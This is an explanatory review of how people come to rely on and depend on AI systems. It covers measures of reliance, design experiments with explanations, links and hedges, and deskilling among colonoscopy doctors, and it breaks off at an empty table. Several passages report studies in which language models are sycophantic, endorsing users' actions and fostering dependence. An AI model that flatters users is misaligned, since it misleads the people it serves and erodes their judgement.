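# Dependence on AI systems: how it develops, how it is measured and how deployment policy can limit it

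## What reliance and dependence are, and how each is measured

A person or organisation is dependent on an AI system when they can no longer function acceptably without it, or could stop using it only with great difficulty or expense. Dependence develops through ordinary use. People repeatedly follow the system's advice or hand it tasks, and after months or years they have lost the skill, the staff or the habit of doing the work another way. Researchers have studied the problem since the early 1980s, when the systems they looked at ran industrial plants and flew aircraft. Much of the recent work concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which generate text on almost any subject.

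### The terms

Reliance means acting on a system's output or handing a task to it. It is a behaviour, so an observer can record it, for example by noting whether a radiologist changed her reading after the software flagged the scan. Trust is a state of mind, a person's willingness to be exposed to a system's errors because they expect it to perform well. People can have one without the other. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a bank customer who does not trust the adviser but follows the advice anyway, having decided that it is still the best option. Trustworthiness is the degree to which the system actually performs as its users need, whatever they believe about it.

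Overreliance is accepting wrong output or delegating tasks the system is not fit to do. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole, perhaps despite having the expertise to act differently. Underreliance is rejecting or ignoring correct output that would have helped.

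Both of these are errors of judgement about a particular case. Dependence is a lasting condition, and Ibrahim and colleagues point out that either can occur without the other. A student who copies one invented fact from a chatbot has overrelied but could stop using it tomorrow. In a clinic whose scan-reading software is nearly always right, doctors may hardly ever accept a wrong result, but if none of them can still read a scan unaided, the clinic has to send patients away when the software goes down. Better software makes this more likely, if anything, because the doctors have less reason to keep practising. Losing a skill through lack of practice, once a system does the work, is called deskilling.

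Emotional reliance, which has little to do with tasks, is turning to an AI system for comfort, company or help regulating one's feelings. It does harm when it becomes compulsive, displaces everything else or reduces a person's autonomy. Companion services are products built to meet this demand through continuing emotional conversation with an AI character. Both the developer, which builds and releases a model, and the deployer, an organisation such as a hospital or school that puts it to use, can act to address harmful reliance. Deployment policy is the rules that a developer, deployer or government sets for how a released system may behave and be used.

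### Forty years of automation research

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the clinic's problem in industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control and people stayed on to supervise and to step in when something went wrong. Stepping in takes skill, and skill fades without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may handle the plant like a beginner. Yet a manual takeover is usually needed when something unusual is already happening, which is when skill matters most. Operators also can't solve the problem by watching more carefully. Vigilance experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot monitor effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display.

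Bainbridge also noticed that the first supervisors of automated plants were former manual operators, who relied on skills that their successors would never acquire. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley divided people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is overreliance on automation. Disuse is neglect of it, and they attributed much of this to false alarms. When a dangerous condition is rare, even a sensitive alarm is usually false, and operators start to ignore it. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without regard for how it affects the people around it, leaving them only the tasks that weren't automated. Parasuraman and Riley argued that abuse leads to misuse and disuse, so whoever designed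 an operator's job is partly to blame for the operator's bad habits.

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, describes cases of both too much and too little reliance. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills refused automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See defined trust as an attitude. They argued against the most cited definition at the time, which was closer to the one given above and treated trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. They objected that a willingness is already an intention to act, and that other factors, such as workload or the effort of engaging the system, intervene between what people think of a machine and what they do with it. Under either definition, trust is distinct from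 reliance, so researchers who want to measure reliance have to observe what people do.

The more lasting idea in their review is calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability and distrust falls short of it. Trust can also be more or less specific. A pilot may trust an autopilot to hold altitude but distrust it near the ground, and it is good for trust to vary by function in this way. Chatbots make this hard because their answers about tax law read as smoothly as their answers about spelling. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the result as an illusion of universal competence.

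### How reliance outgrows trustworthiness

People would calibrate their reliance well if they received accurate signals of how a system performs, but a language model mostly gives them other signals, starting with its tone. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had three models released in 2024 answer about 7,500 exam questions in each of five languages and attach an expression of certainty or doubt to each answer. About 15% of the answers that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave in strongly certain terms were wrong, compared with 39% for the larger version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 49% for the smaller one. The two Llama models were no more accurate when they sounded sure than when they hedged.

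Rathi and colleagues then showed bilingual participants hard geography questions with only the opening words of an answer, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. People relied less on hedged answers, so honest wording would help, but they discounted hedges in languages where hedging is common. GPT-4o expressed doubt far more often in Japanese than in English, and the same speakers gave it less weight in Japanese. Earlier experiments had also found that people rely most on plain answers with no marker of certainty, which models usually produce unless someone asks for a marker. The error rates here come from models replaced long ago, but readers' habits probably change more slowly.

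Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, gives people a second bad signal. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on requests for personal advice. The models endorsed the user's actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. On posts from a Reddit forum where members had voted the poster at fault in a quarrel, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

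Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or a more candid one. Those who used the flattering model were more convinced that they had been right (by about 25% on the rating scale) and less willing to make amends (by about 10%). They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Participants therefore trusted the model more when its advice was worse, and a developer who trains the next model on users' ratings will make it more flattering still. However, the experiment measured intentions after a single conversation, not whether people actually returned, which would be stronger evidence.

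Bainbridge wrote that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long period. But a system can also appear to work acceptably because nobody notices its errors. Suppose that 2% of a system's answers are wrong, and that a user who checks every answer recognises half of the wrong ones. She will see, on average, one mistake in a hundred answers, and she has a 61% chance of seeing none in fifty. If she relaxes and checks only one answer in five, she will see one mistake in five hundred. The system is just as unreliable as before, but her experience now seems to justify checking less. This can easily lead to automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary information from other sources.

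### When checking pays

Some of this retreat from checking is a reasonable response to its price. Take a bookkeeper who uses a chatbot to sort invoices for tax purposes. Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, d the chance that a check catches the error, L the loss from an error that gets through, and c the cost of the check. If she does not check, she expects to lose p × L on each answer. If she does, she pays c and still loses p × (1 − d) × L on the errors she misses. The check therefore saves her p × d × L, and it pays when

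p × d × L > c

With an error rate of 2%, a 50% chance of catching the error and a loss of $500, the check saves an average of $5. If it takes $8 worth of her time, she will skip it, which is reasonable given only her own costs. But the $500 may be only her share of the loss, for the hours she spends redoing the filing. If the client's penalty and the trouble for everyone else bring the full loss to $5,000, the same check saves an average of $50, more than six times its cost. She can therefore overrely without being lazy or gullible, because she bears the full cost of checking but only a tenth of the loss from an error.

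In practice she does not know p and has to estimate it from the mistakes she has seen. After the run above, in which she saw one mistake in five hundred answers, a check would seem to be worth 50 cents.

The rule also shows why better models may not solve the problem. At an error rate of 4%, the check returns $10, so the bookkeeper does it, catches half the errors, and sends out two wrong answers in every hundred. If the developer halves the error rate, the check returns only $5, so she stops checking and still sends out two wrong answers in every hundred. Her expected cost per answer drops from $18 to $10, but her clients are no better off. Ibrahim and colleagues also worry that a more capable system's errors are more convincing and so harder to detect, which would lower d in the formula.

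Lack of practice also lowers d. If the bookkeeper has sorted no invoices herself for three years and would catch only 5% of errors, checking returns $5 even when she answers for the full $5,000, so making her liable no longer gets her to check. A checker who is out of practice may also overturn right answers. If she does this to one right answer in a hundred, at $500 each, it costs her $4.90 per answer checked, nearly all of the $5 return in the original example. Checking less also gives her less practice, which makes checking even less worthwhile. Bainbridge had pointed out that a plant's owners install a computer because it decides better than the operator, then ask the operator to judge whether it is deciding well. Designers can also improve c and d. *In Search of Verifiability*, a 2023 paper on AI explanations, holds that explanations help only as far as they let people verify the answer.

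### The two-stage test

To tell whether someone overrelied on advice, a researcher needs to know what the person would have done without it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore adopted a procedure from older research on human advisers. A participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again. The researchers then compute two ratios.

Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the right answer when they started out wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their answer when they started out right and the AI was wrong. Both are proportions, and a perfect score on each is 1. A shortfall is underreliance in the first measure and overreliance in the second.

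Cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start do not count when measuring reliance, because if the person keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

Suppose someone judges 100 hotel reviews as genuine or fake, which was the task Schemmer and colleagues used, with these invented results:

| Before the advice | Cases | After the advice | Right at the end |
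|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | The person keeps the answer | 60 |
| Only the AI right | 25 | The person switches in 20 | 20 |
| Only the person right | 10 | The person holds firm in 4 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 5 | The person keeps the answer | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 84 |

Relative AI reliance is 20 out of 25, or 0.8, and relative self-reliance is 4 out of 10, or 0.4. The person alone would have scored 70 and the AI alone 85. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only when the person and the AI together score higher than either would alone, so a score of 84 falls just short. The person kept their own answer over the AI's nine times, and the AI was right in five of those cases, so accepting its answer every time would have raised the score to 85.

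A simpler study would have recorded only how often the final answer matched the AI's, which here is 91 times out of 100. That rate is compatible with both nearly ideal and very poor judgement about when to switch. In 65 of the 91 cases, the person and the AI agreed before any advice appeared, and the other 26 could be good switches or bad ones. Two people with the same starting answers could both agree with the AI 91 times and have very different scores. One who switched in all 25 cases where only the AI was right, and in one where it was wrong, would score 94. One who made 16 good switches and 10 bad ones would score 76.

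Whether this person is overrelying depends on which test researchers use. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists three in current use. Under the first, reliance is excessive when people accept advice more often than it is right. The person fails this test, having accepted 91% of advice that was 85% accurate. Under the second, reliance is excessive when people accept wrong advice at a higher rate than right advice. The person passes, having accepted 11 of the 15 wrong suggestions and 80 of the 85 right ones. The third compares the rate of bad switches with the rate of good ones. The person passes again, having made 6 of 10 possible bad switches and 20 of 25 possible good ones.

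Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain the source of this confusion in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. When a team does better than the human but worse than the AI, researchers who go through the errors often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice. The result still looks like underreliance, because the team would have done better by always following the AI. In the example, perfect use of both sources would score 95, which is 11 points above the team's 84. Six of those points were lost by accepting wrong advice and five by refusing right advice.

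Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability of following the AI when the person and the AI disagree, here 26 out of 35, or 74%. They compare it with the rate of an ideal reasoner who has the same information, and they measure the gap in lost payoff. An ideal reasoner who could always tell good advice from bad would follow the AI 25 times out of 35. Our reviewer followed it 26 times. That extra case accounts for one lost point, and the reviewer lost the other ten by following the AI in the wrong cases. Whether the reviewer relies too much or too little depends on the information in the reviews. If they held no better clues than the reviewer's own hunches, the ideal reasoner would follow the AI all 35 times, and the same reviewer would count as underrelying. Telling people to trust the AI more, or less, does not help someone who already relies on it at about the right rate but cannot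 tell when to follow it.

Measured results vary widely. In the Schemmer experiment, participants who received advice alone had a relative AI reliance of 0.30 and a relative self-reliance of 0.72, which is mostly underreliance. But the researchers had chosen reviews so that the AI was right on only half of them, and had not told participants how accurate it was, so ignoring the advice was not unreasonable. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of trials without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Later studies, including *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), also used both ratios, and there is good reason to report both. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that used examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered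 relative self-reliance, so reporting only one ratio would have made them look like a success or a failure, depending on which was reported.

Questionnaires cannot replace measures of behaviour. In the experiments of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance on a system accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies with objective measures and likewise concluded that trust scores do not show whether reliance is appropriate. Twenty of the 22 studies used the two-stage design. Twenty also studied novices, so there is little evidence on how experienced professionals rely on AI in their own field.

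### Questions without a correct answer

Both ratios can be calculated only when the correct answer is known. When someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a job or how to word an apology, nobody can mark the advice right or wrong, so it can't be sorted into the table above. People don't necessarily examine such advice carefully, either. According to research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), people who agree with an AI's conclusion may look less closely at its reasoning.

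Ibrahim and colleagues add that a conversation has no clear moment of decision. A user may keep one paragraph of an answer, drop another and adopt its framing of the problem without noticing. The test also requires people to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's. Chatbot users often ask before forming an answer, and may never form one, so a procedure that forces them to think first may well make them look more independent than they are in everyday use.

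Ibrahim and colleagues propose alternatives, including measuring how much of a model's text survives into the user's final draft, recording whether users open the sources, and planting errors to see whether users notice them. For advice, they would look at outcomes, days or weeks later if necessary. A user who relied on the model and didn't reach the desired outcome would count as overreliant. This definition doesn't require knowing the correct answer, but it would also count users who followed good advice and were unlucky. The desired outcome may also be the wrong thing to ask about. In the Cheng experiments, participants who talked to the flattering model were more satisfied but less inclined to repair the relationship. Other researchers grade whole conversations on scales of severity.

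### Measuring dependence

A two-stage test takes about an hour, which is too short to show dependence. Suppose the hotel reviewer could judge 80 reviews out of 100 correctly before she used the AI, and can now judge 70. The test would record 70 as her ability, and the two ratios would not show that it used to be higher or that she could not go back to working alone. Four other measures come closer to measuring dependence.

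The most direct measure is to take the system away for a while and compare people's performance with how they did before they had it. Bainbridge's point about generations limits this comparison, because people who learned the job with the system in place have no earlier performance to measure. Researchers need to compare them with a group that learned without it. The result also has to be judged against what the work requires. Few people mind being slower at mental arithmetic, since calculators are reliable and the skill is narrow. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that language models are less dependable across the subjects people bring to them, and that they put broader skills at risk, such as writing and critical reasoning, which people need for judging everything else, including the model's answers.

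Distress when the system is unavailable matters most as a measure of emotional reliance, where there may be no task to score. Researchers can question users during an outage or after a product closes, or ask them to go without the system for a week and record their mood. Annoyance alone is weak evidence of dependence, since people are also annoyed when their internet connection fails. Stronger signs are that a user cannot stop thinking about the service or has nobody else to turn to, and a good questionnaire would cover both.

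Another measure is the share of decisions that a person or organisation routes through the system, tracked over time. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) took a similar approach to personal advice. It reports five studies with 3,075 participants, including one that followed a representative sample of Americans for three weeks. By the end, users of a sycophantic model were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their interactions with other people. A high share alone does not show dependence, since a firm may process every invoice with a program it could replace within days. But a share that keeps rising while the alternatives fall out of use is an early sign of dependence, and usage records often already contain the figures.

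For organisations, the decisive measure is the time and cost of replacing the system. The time is the number of days until work is back to an acceptable standard, and the cost includes new contracts, retraining staff, and testing the replacement on the organisation's own cases. If the plan is to return to human work, the estimate depends on whether the people who could do it are still employed there. If the plan is to use another supplier, the estimate has to allow for other customers switching at the same time. Ibrahim and colleagues note that many organisations in a sector may buy the same AI system, so a fault in it affects all of them at once. A manager can estimate most of this in advance and test the estimate by switching the system off for a day.

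## Experiments that change how advice is shown

Designers can try to limit overreliance without changing the model, for example by delaying its advice, explaining it, linking it to sources or attaching a warning. Such changes improved appropriate reliance in seven of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, worsened it in five and had no explicit effect in six. A design that makes people warier can also discourage them from following good advice.

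### Making people think first

The best-known experiment is in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). It borrowed an idea from medicine, where checklists and compulsory pauses interrupt a doctor's snap judgement. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions.

The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, but for a quarter of the meals it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else. Two of the designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these added a note when the AI was unsure. The other three withheld the suggestion at first. One required people to give their own answer before seeing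 the suggestion and then let them revise it, one made them wait 30 seconds while the screen claimed that the AI was processing the image, and one showed the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

When the suggestion was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time if it appeared at once and 48% of the time if there was an obstacle. With an obstacle, they found the right ingredient 27% of the time, up from 8%. But people who worked on the same meals without AI found it 49% of the time, so more than half of the loss in accuracy remained. The effects of the three obstacles did not differ significantly.

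Across all the meals, however, the obstacles made almost no difference. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time with them and 56% without. Because they did much better when the suggestion was wrong, they must have done worse when it was right. Three of every twelve suggestions were wrong, so these averages imply that success on the right ones fell from about 72% to 67%. This estimate is rough because the two overall averages behind it are uncertain.

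Buçinca and colleagues also concluded, on limited evidence, that people liked the most effective designs least, and later papers often repeat this. Participants gave the designs with obstacles slightly lower marks for trust and for willingness to use the system often, but both differences could be due to chance. They did find these designs more complex. The main support for the conclusion is that people who trusted and liked a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. This correlation could mean that effective designs annoy people, or that people who trust a system check it less.

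Later experiments are less encouraging. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

Language models often produce a plan or a long draft, so there is no single suggestion to hold back. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five office tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before their final verdict, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

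The group given questions about assumptions accepted fewer flawed plans than the group given what-if questions, and according to the paper's abstract, the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. But neither group differed significantly from the control group in how often it accepted flawed or sound plans. In one adjusted analysis, the assumptions group gave less accurate verdicts than the control group. Making people think first therefore has decent support for single suggestions but very little for longer work. The 30-second wait from 2021 still seems to be the main test of deliberate delays.

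### Explanations and source links

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) noted in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that the obstacles in the meal experiment had also reduced reliance on correct suggestions, and they looked for a way to reduce overreliance without such obstacles. Earlier studies had mostly found that explanations left overreliance unchanged or made it worse. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that this was because the explanations took too much work to check. If an AI estimates the calories in a meal and lists its estimate for each ingredient, checking the list takes about as much effort as making the estimate oneself, so people may as well accept the total.

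In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, explanations did not change how often people accepted a wrong answer. On harder mazes, where checking the explanation was much less work than solving the maze, explanations made people less likely to accept a wrong answer. Explanations helped more when they were simpler and when correct answers paid more. These results would be expected if people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they lose by getting it wrong, since a good explanation reduces the effort and a bonus increases the loss.

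A chatbot's explanation is usually more text from the same chatbot, which a reader cannot check just by reading it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared such explanations with links to sources. The 308 participants answered hard factual questions with help from a fictional assistant, whose responses the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity. The table shows how often participants submitted the assistant's answer as their own.

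| What came with the answer | Accepted when wrong | Accepted when right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 67.2% |
| An explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% |
| Source links | 68.2% | 73.4% |
| An explanation and links | 76.9% | 79.9% |

(People accepted bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people more inclined to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong, while links helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Chatbots explain their answers by default, so comparing the second and fourth rows probably best shows what links would add in practice. In that comparison, links cut acceptance of wrong answers by about six points without reducing acceptance of right ones. With links, people took about 13 seconds longer on right answers and 23 seconds longer on wrong ones.

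Participants opened a link in only 22% to 28% of cases, but 45 wrote that they had gone against the assistant when its sources contradicted it. Others wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Links to irrelevant or invented pages would make an answer seem just as credible but give readers nothing to check it against.

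Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, so software that highlights such contradictions might also help.

### Warnings and expressions of doubt

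Rathi and colleagues found that people rely less on hedged answers, and the difference can be very large. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 4% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's".

Microsoft's design guidance recommends first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In the 2024 experiment behind this advice, people answered yes-or-no medical questions with help from a fictional search engine that was wrong half the time. When half of its answers carried a first-person hedge, participants' accuracy rose from 64% to 73%. Within that group, accuracy when the engine was wrong was 52% with a hedge and 44% without. When the engine was right, the figures were 89% and 92%. With an impersonal hedge ("There is uncertainty, but it seems"), accuracy was 15 points higher on wrong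 answers and 12 points lower on right ones than without a hedge.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was right. The hedges probably worked by making people more careful in general, and a model that hedged mainly when it was wrong should do better. But people without AI scored 74%, slightly more than those with the hedging engine, and first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system.

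Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three other designs in a study of 400 people, using the two-stage test and advice from GPT-4o. The first was a standing warning to verify the answer. The second coloured the words the model was least sure of. The third, borrowed from AI tutors, gave the reasoning but left people to work out the answer.

On logic questions from a law school entrance test, people who saw none of these features followed bad advice 56% of the time and good advice 66% of the time. With the warning, the figures were 44% and 71%. They were 38% and 52% when the uncertain words were coloured, and 37% and 58% when the answer was left out. Only the warning significantly improved the balance between following good advice and rejecting bad advice, although the drops in following good advice in the other two groups could be due to chance.

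The warning did not have the same effect on the second task, estimating the number of beans in a jar, where none of the designs improved the balance. Leaving out the final figure reduced the share of people who moved towards bad advice from 85% to 57%, but it also reduced the share who moved towards good advice from 91% to 67%. Some people evidently skipped the arithmetic and kept their first guess. No design significantly improved final scores on either task.

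Professionals may do better with warnings about particular answers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 doctors with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors in three of the recommendations. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three language models. This group's diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

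This test is more realistic than most because it used a recent model and doctors were free to ignore its advice. However, the score combines cases with right and wrong advice, so it does not show whether the traffic light also made doctors less likely to follow good advice. The advice also contained errors in half the cases, so doctors had more to gain than usual from being suspicious of it.

### When friction is worth its cost

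An obvious objection to all this is that friction spoils a system that is usually right. Let q be the share of advice that is wrong, g the increase in correct decisions when the advice is wrong, and l the decrease when it is right. Friction increases the total number of correct decisions when

q × g > (1 − q) × l

In the meal experiment, g was 19 points and l about 5, so the obstacles would have no net effect on accuracy if about 21% of the advice was wrong. The simulated AI was wrong 25% of the time, close to that rate, so the obstacles made almost no difference overall. If it had been wrong 5% of the time and people had reacted in the same way, the obstacles would have led to about four fewer correct decisions in every hundred. A 30-second wait would also have added 50 minutes per hundred answers.

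So the objection is correct when all mistakes do equal harm, but often they don't. A doctor who rejects a sound prescription may lose a few minutes getting a second opinion, while one who accepts a wrong dose may kill the patient. At an error rate of 5%, the obstacles are worth having if following wrong advice does more than five times as much harm as ignoring right advice, not counting the time they take. At 1%, it has to do about 26 times as much harm. Some decisions in medicine and engineering would meet that threshold, but few decisions about emails would.

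The same calculation can favour a feature that increases overreliance. In the Kim experiment, adding an explanation to a bare answer lowered people's accuracy by 4.6 points when the answer was wrong and raised it by 11 points when it was right. People would therefore get more correct answers with explanations unless the assistant was wrong more than 70% of the time. A designer who looked only at overreliance would remove the explanations and leave most users worse off.

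It is usually better to add friction only where errors are likely. Suppose a system is wrong 5% of the time, and a second model flags ten answers in a hundred, including three of the five wrong ones. The flagged answers are wrong 30% of the time, which is above the break-even point, and users can read the other ninety without interruption. The doctors' traffic light works this way. But seven of the ten flags are false alarms, and people learn to ignore false alarms. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give to language models, cites research in which forcing designs made automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians.

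### From the laboratory to a product

A commercial developer has further reasons to avoid friction. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, people rated the assistant lower with any of the three designs than without them, and ratings for the coloured words were significantly lower on every scale. Outside the laboratory, annoyed users can switch to a competitor. The developer then loses their subscriptions, but it bears little of the loss from wrong advice.

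As with flattery, users' ratings are a poor guide to which features help. Kim and colleagues asked people to rate how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Explanations raised the score for wrong answers from 2.8 to 5.5, the same as for right answers with explanations. A developer who follows ratings will therefore keep explanations even if they often mislead. Links also raised ratings, which gives developers a commercial reason to include them. Developers can be expected to add links and a line of small print on their own initiative. Making people decide first is more likely to come from a regulator or from a deployer that has to answer for the errors, such as a hospital. Microsoft warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with the system's actual users.

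Even a careful test may not predict what happens after months of use. The meal, links and warning experiments each took people about 10 to 15 minutes, and their AI systems were wrong in a quarter to a half of cases. Someone who uses a good chatbot every day sees far fewer errors and has less reason to watch for them. People who read a warning on the first day may stop noticing it after months of use, and people who have to enter their own answer first can learn to type anything just to continue.

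Short experiments may also miss the main benefit of deciding first. A radiologist who reads every scan before seeing the software's answer gets practice on every scan. This may not make her more accurate today, but it may help her keep the ability to read scans on her own three years from now. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign working professionals to the two designs for a year or more, then test them without the software.

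## Colonoscopy: doctors' detection rates after AI was introduced

Colonoscopy has provided the closest thing so far to a long-term test on working professionals. The doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Patients whose doctors find more adenomas are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, so performance is usually measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Detection software analyses the camera's video as the doctor works and draws a box around anything that looks like a growth.

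*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that adopted this software in late 2021. The clinics were part of a larger trial that switched the software on and off automatically by date, so the doctors still did many examinations unaided. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each clinic, when doctors were still getting used to the software.

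The doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience. Before the AI software was introduced, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without the software, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Budzyń and colleagues then checked whether other differences could explain the fall. They considered the patient's age, sex and symptoms, sedation, bowel cleansing, the clinic, and the doctor's specialty, sex and experience. Only the patient's age, sex and alarm symptoms (such as bleeding) predicted detection well enough on their own to enter the final model, which also adjusted for differences between doctors. After these adjustments, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before the software arrived, almost the same drop as without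 the adjustments.

### What else changed at the clinics

A before-and-after comparison can show that detection fell, but other changes in the same months could be the cause. In this case, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 after, including those done with AI.

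In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Venet Osmani suggested that doctors might have found less simply because they were tired or hurried. This is possible, but the study counted only diagnostic examinations. Some of the extra ones presumably replaced screening examinations, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than these figures imply. The study also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a critique for American specialists, considers an important gap.

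The later group of patients included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, and Budzyń and colleagues argue that this makes the fall in detection more striking. But the later patients were also younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and age matters more than sex. Patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma compared with younger patients. The adjustment used only two age bands, and the clinics had no recorded reason for the examination in 37% of cases, so the adjustment could easily have missed part of the change in patients.

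Assigning patients by date is one of the study's strengths, because it prevents doctors from choosing which patients to examine unaided. Zhou notes, however, that the paper does not make clear whether every patient in the later unaided group was assigned this way.

On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% when they worked alone a few months earlier, although this difference could be due to chance. The doctors may have become so much less careful that the software could not make up for it, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Data from similar clinics that did not adopt the software would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

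### Lost skill or changed habits

Even if the software caused the fall in detection rates, the doctors may not have lost skill. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose skill in three months, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead. Romańczyk told Science in Poland that he and his colleagues do not know whether doctors see less without the software or examine patients differently.

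The doctors had also kept in practice, doing 648 unaided examinations in the later period compared with 795 in the earlier one. Losing skills through disuse probably takes longer. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. When they lost it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. A more likely explanation for the Polish result is that doctors got used to waiting for a box to appear. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's eyes travelled less across the screen when detection software was on, but the experiment did not test whether the habit persists once the software is off.

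In a letter to the journal, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) described the change as "skill reallocation". They suggested that doctors may watch less closely for growths and put more effort into other parts of the examination, such as bringing hidden folds of the bowel into view. They argued that this becomes unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need if the tool is missing or wrong. Another letter noted that the study had not counted sessile serrated lesions, a different kind of growth that can also lead to cancer. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori agreed that the loss might be greater for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort. They described their study as a source of hypotheses and called for trials to test them.

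### Later studies

The most direct follow-up is a Norwegian study, which Mori also worked on. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, while and after they used the software. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, whether or not it was an adenoma, so the table's rows are not comparable with each other.

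| Doctors | Unaided, before | With AI | Unaided, after first use |
|---|---|---|---|
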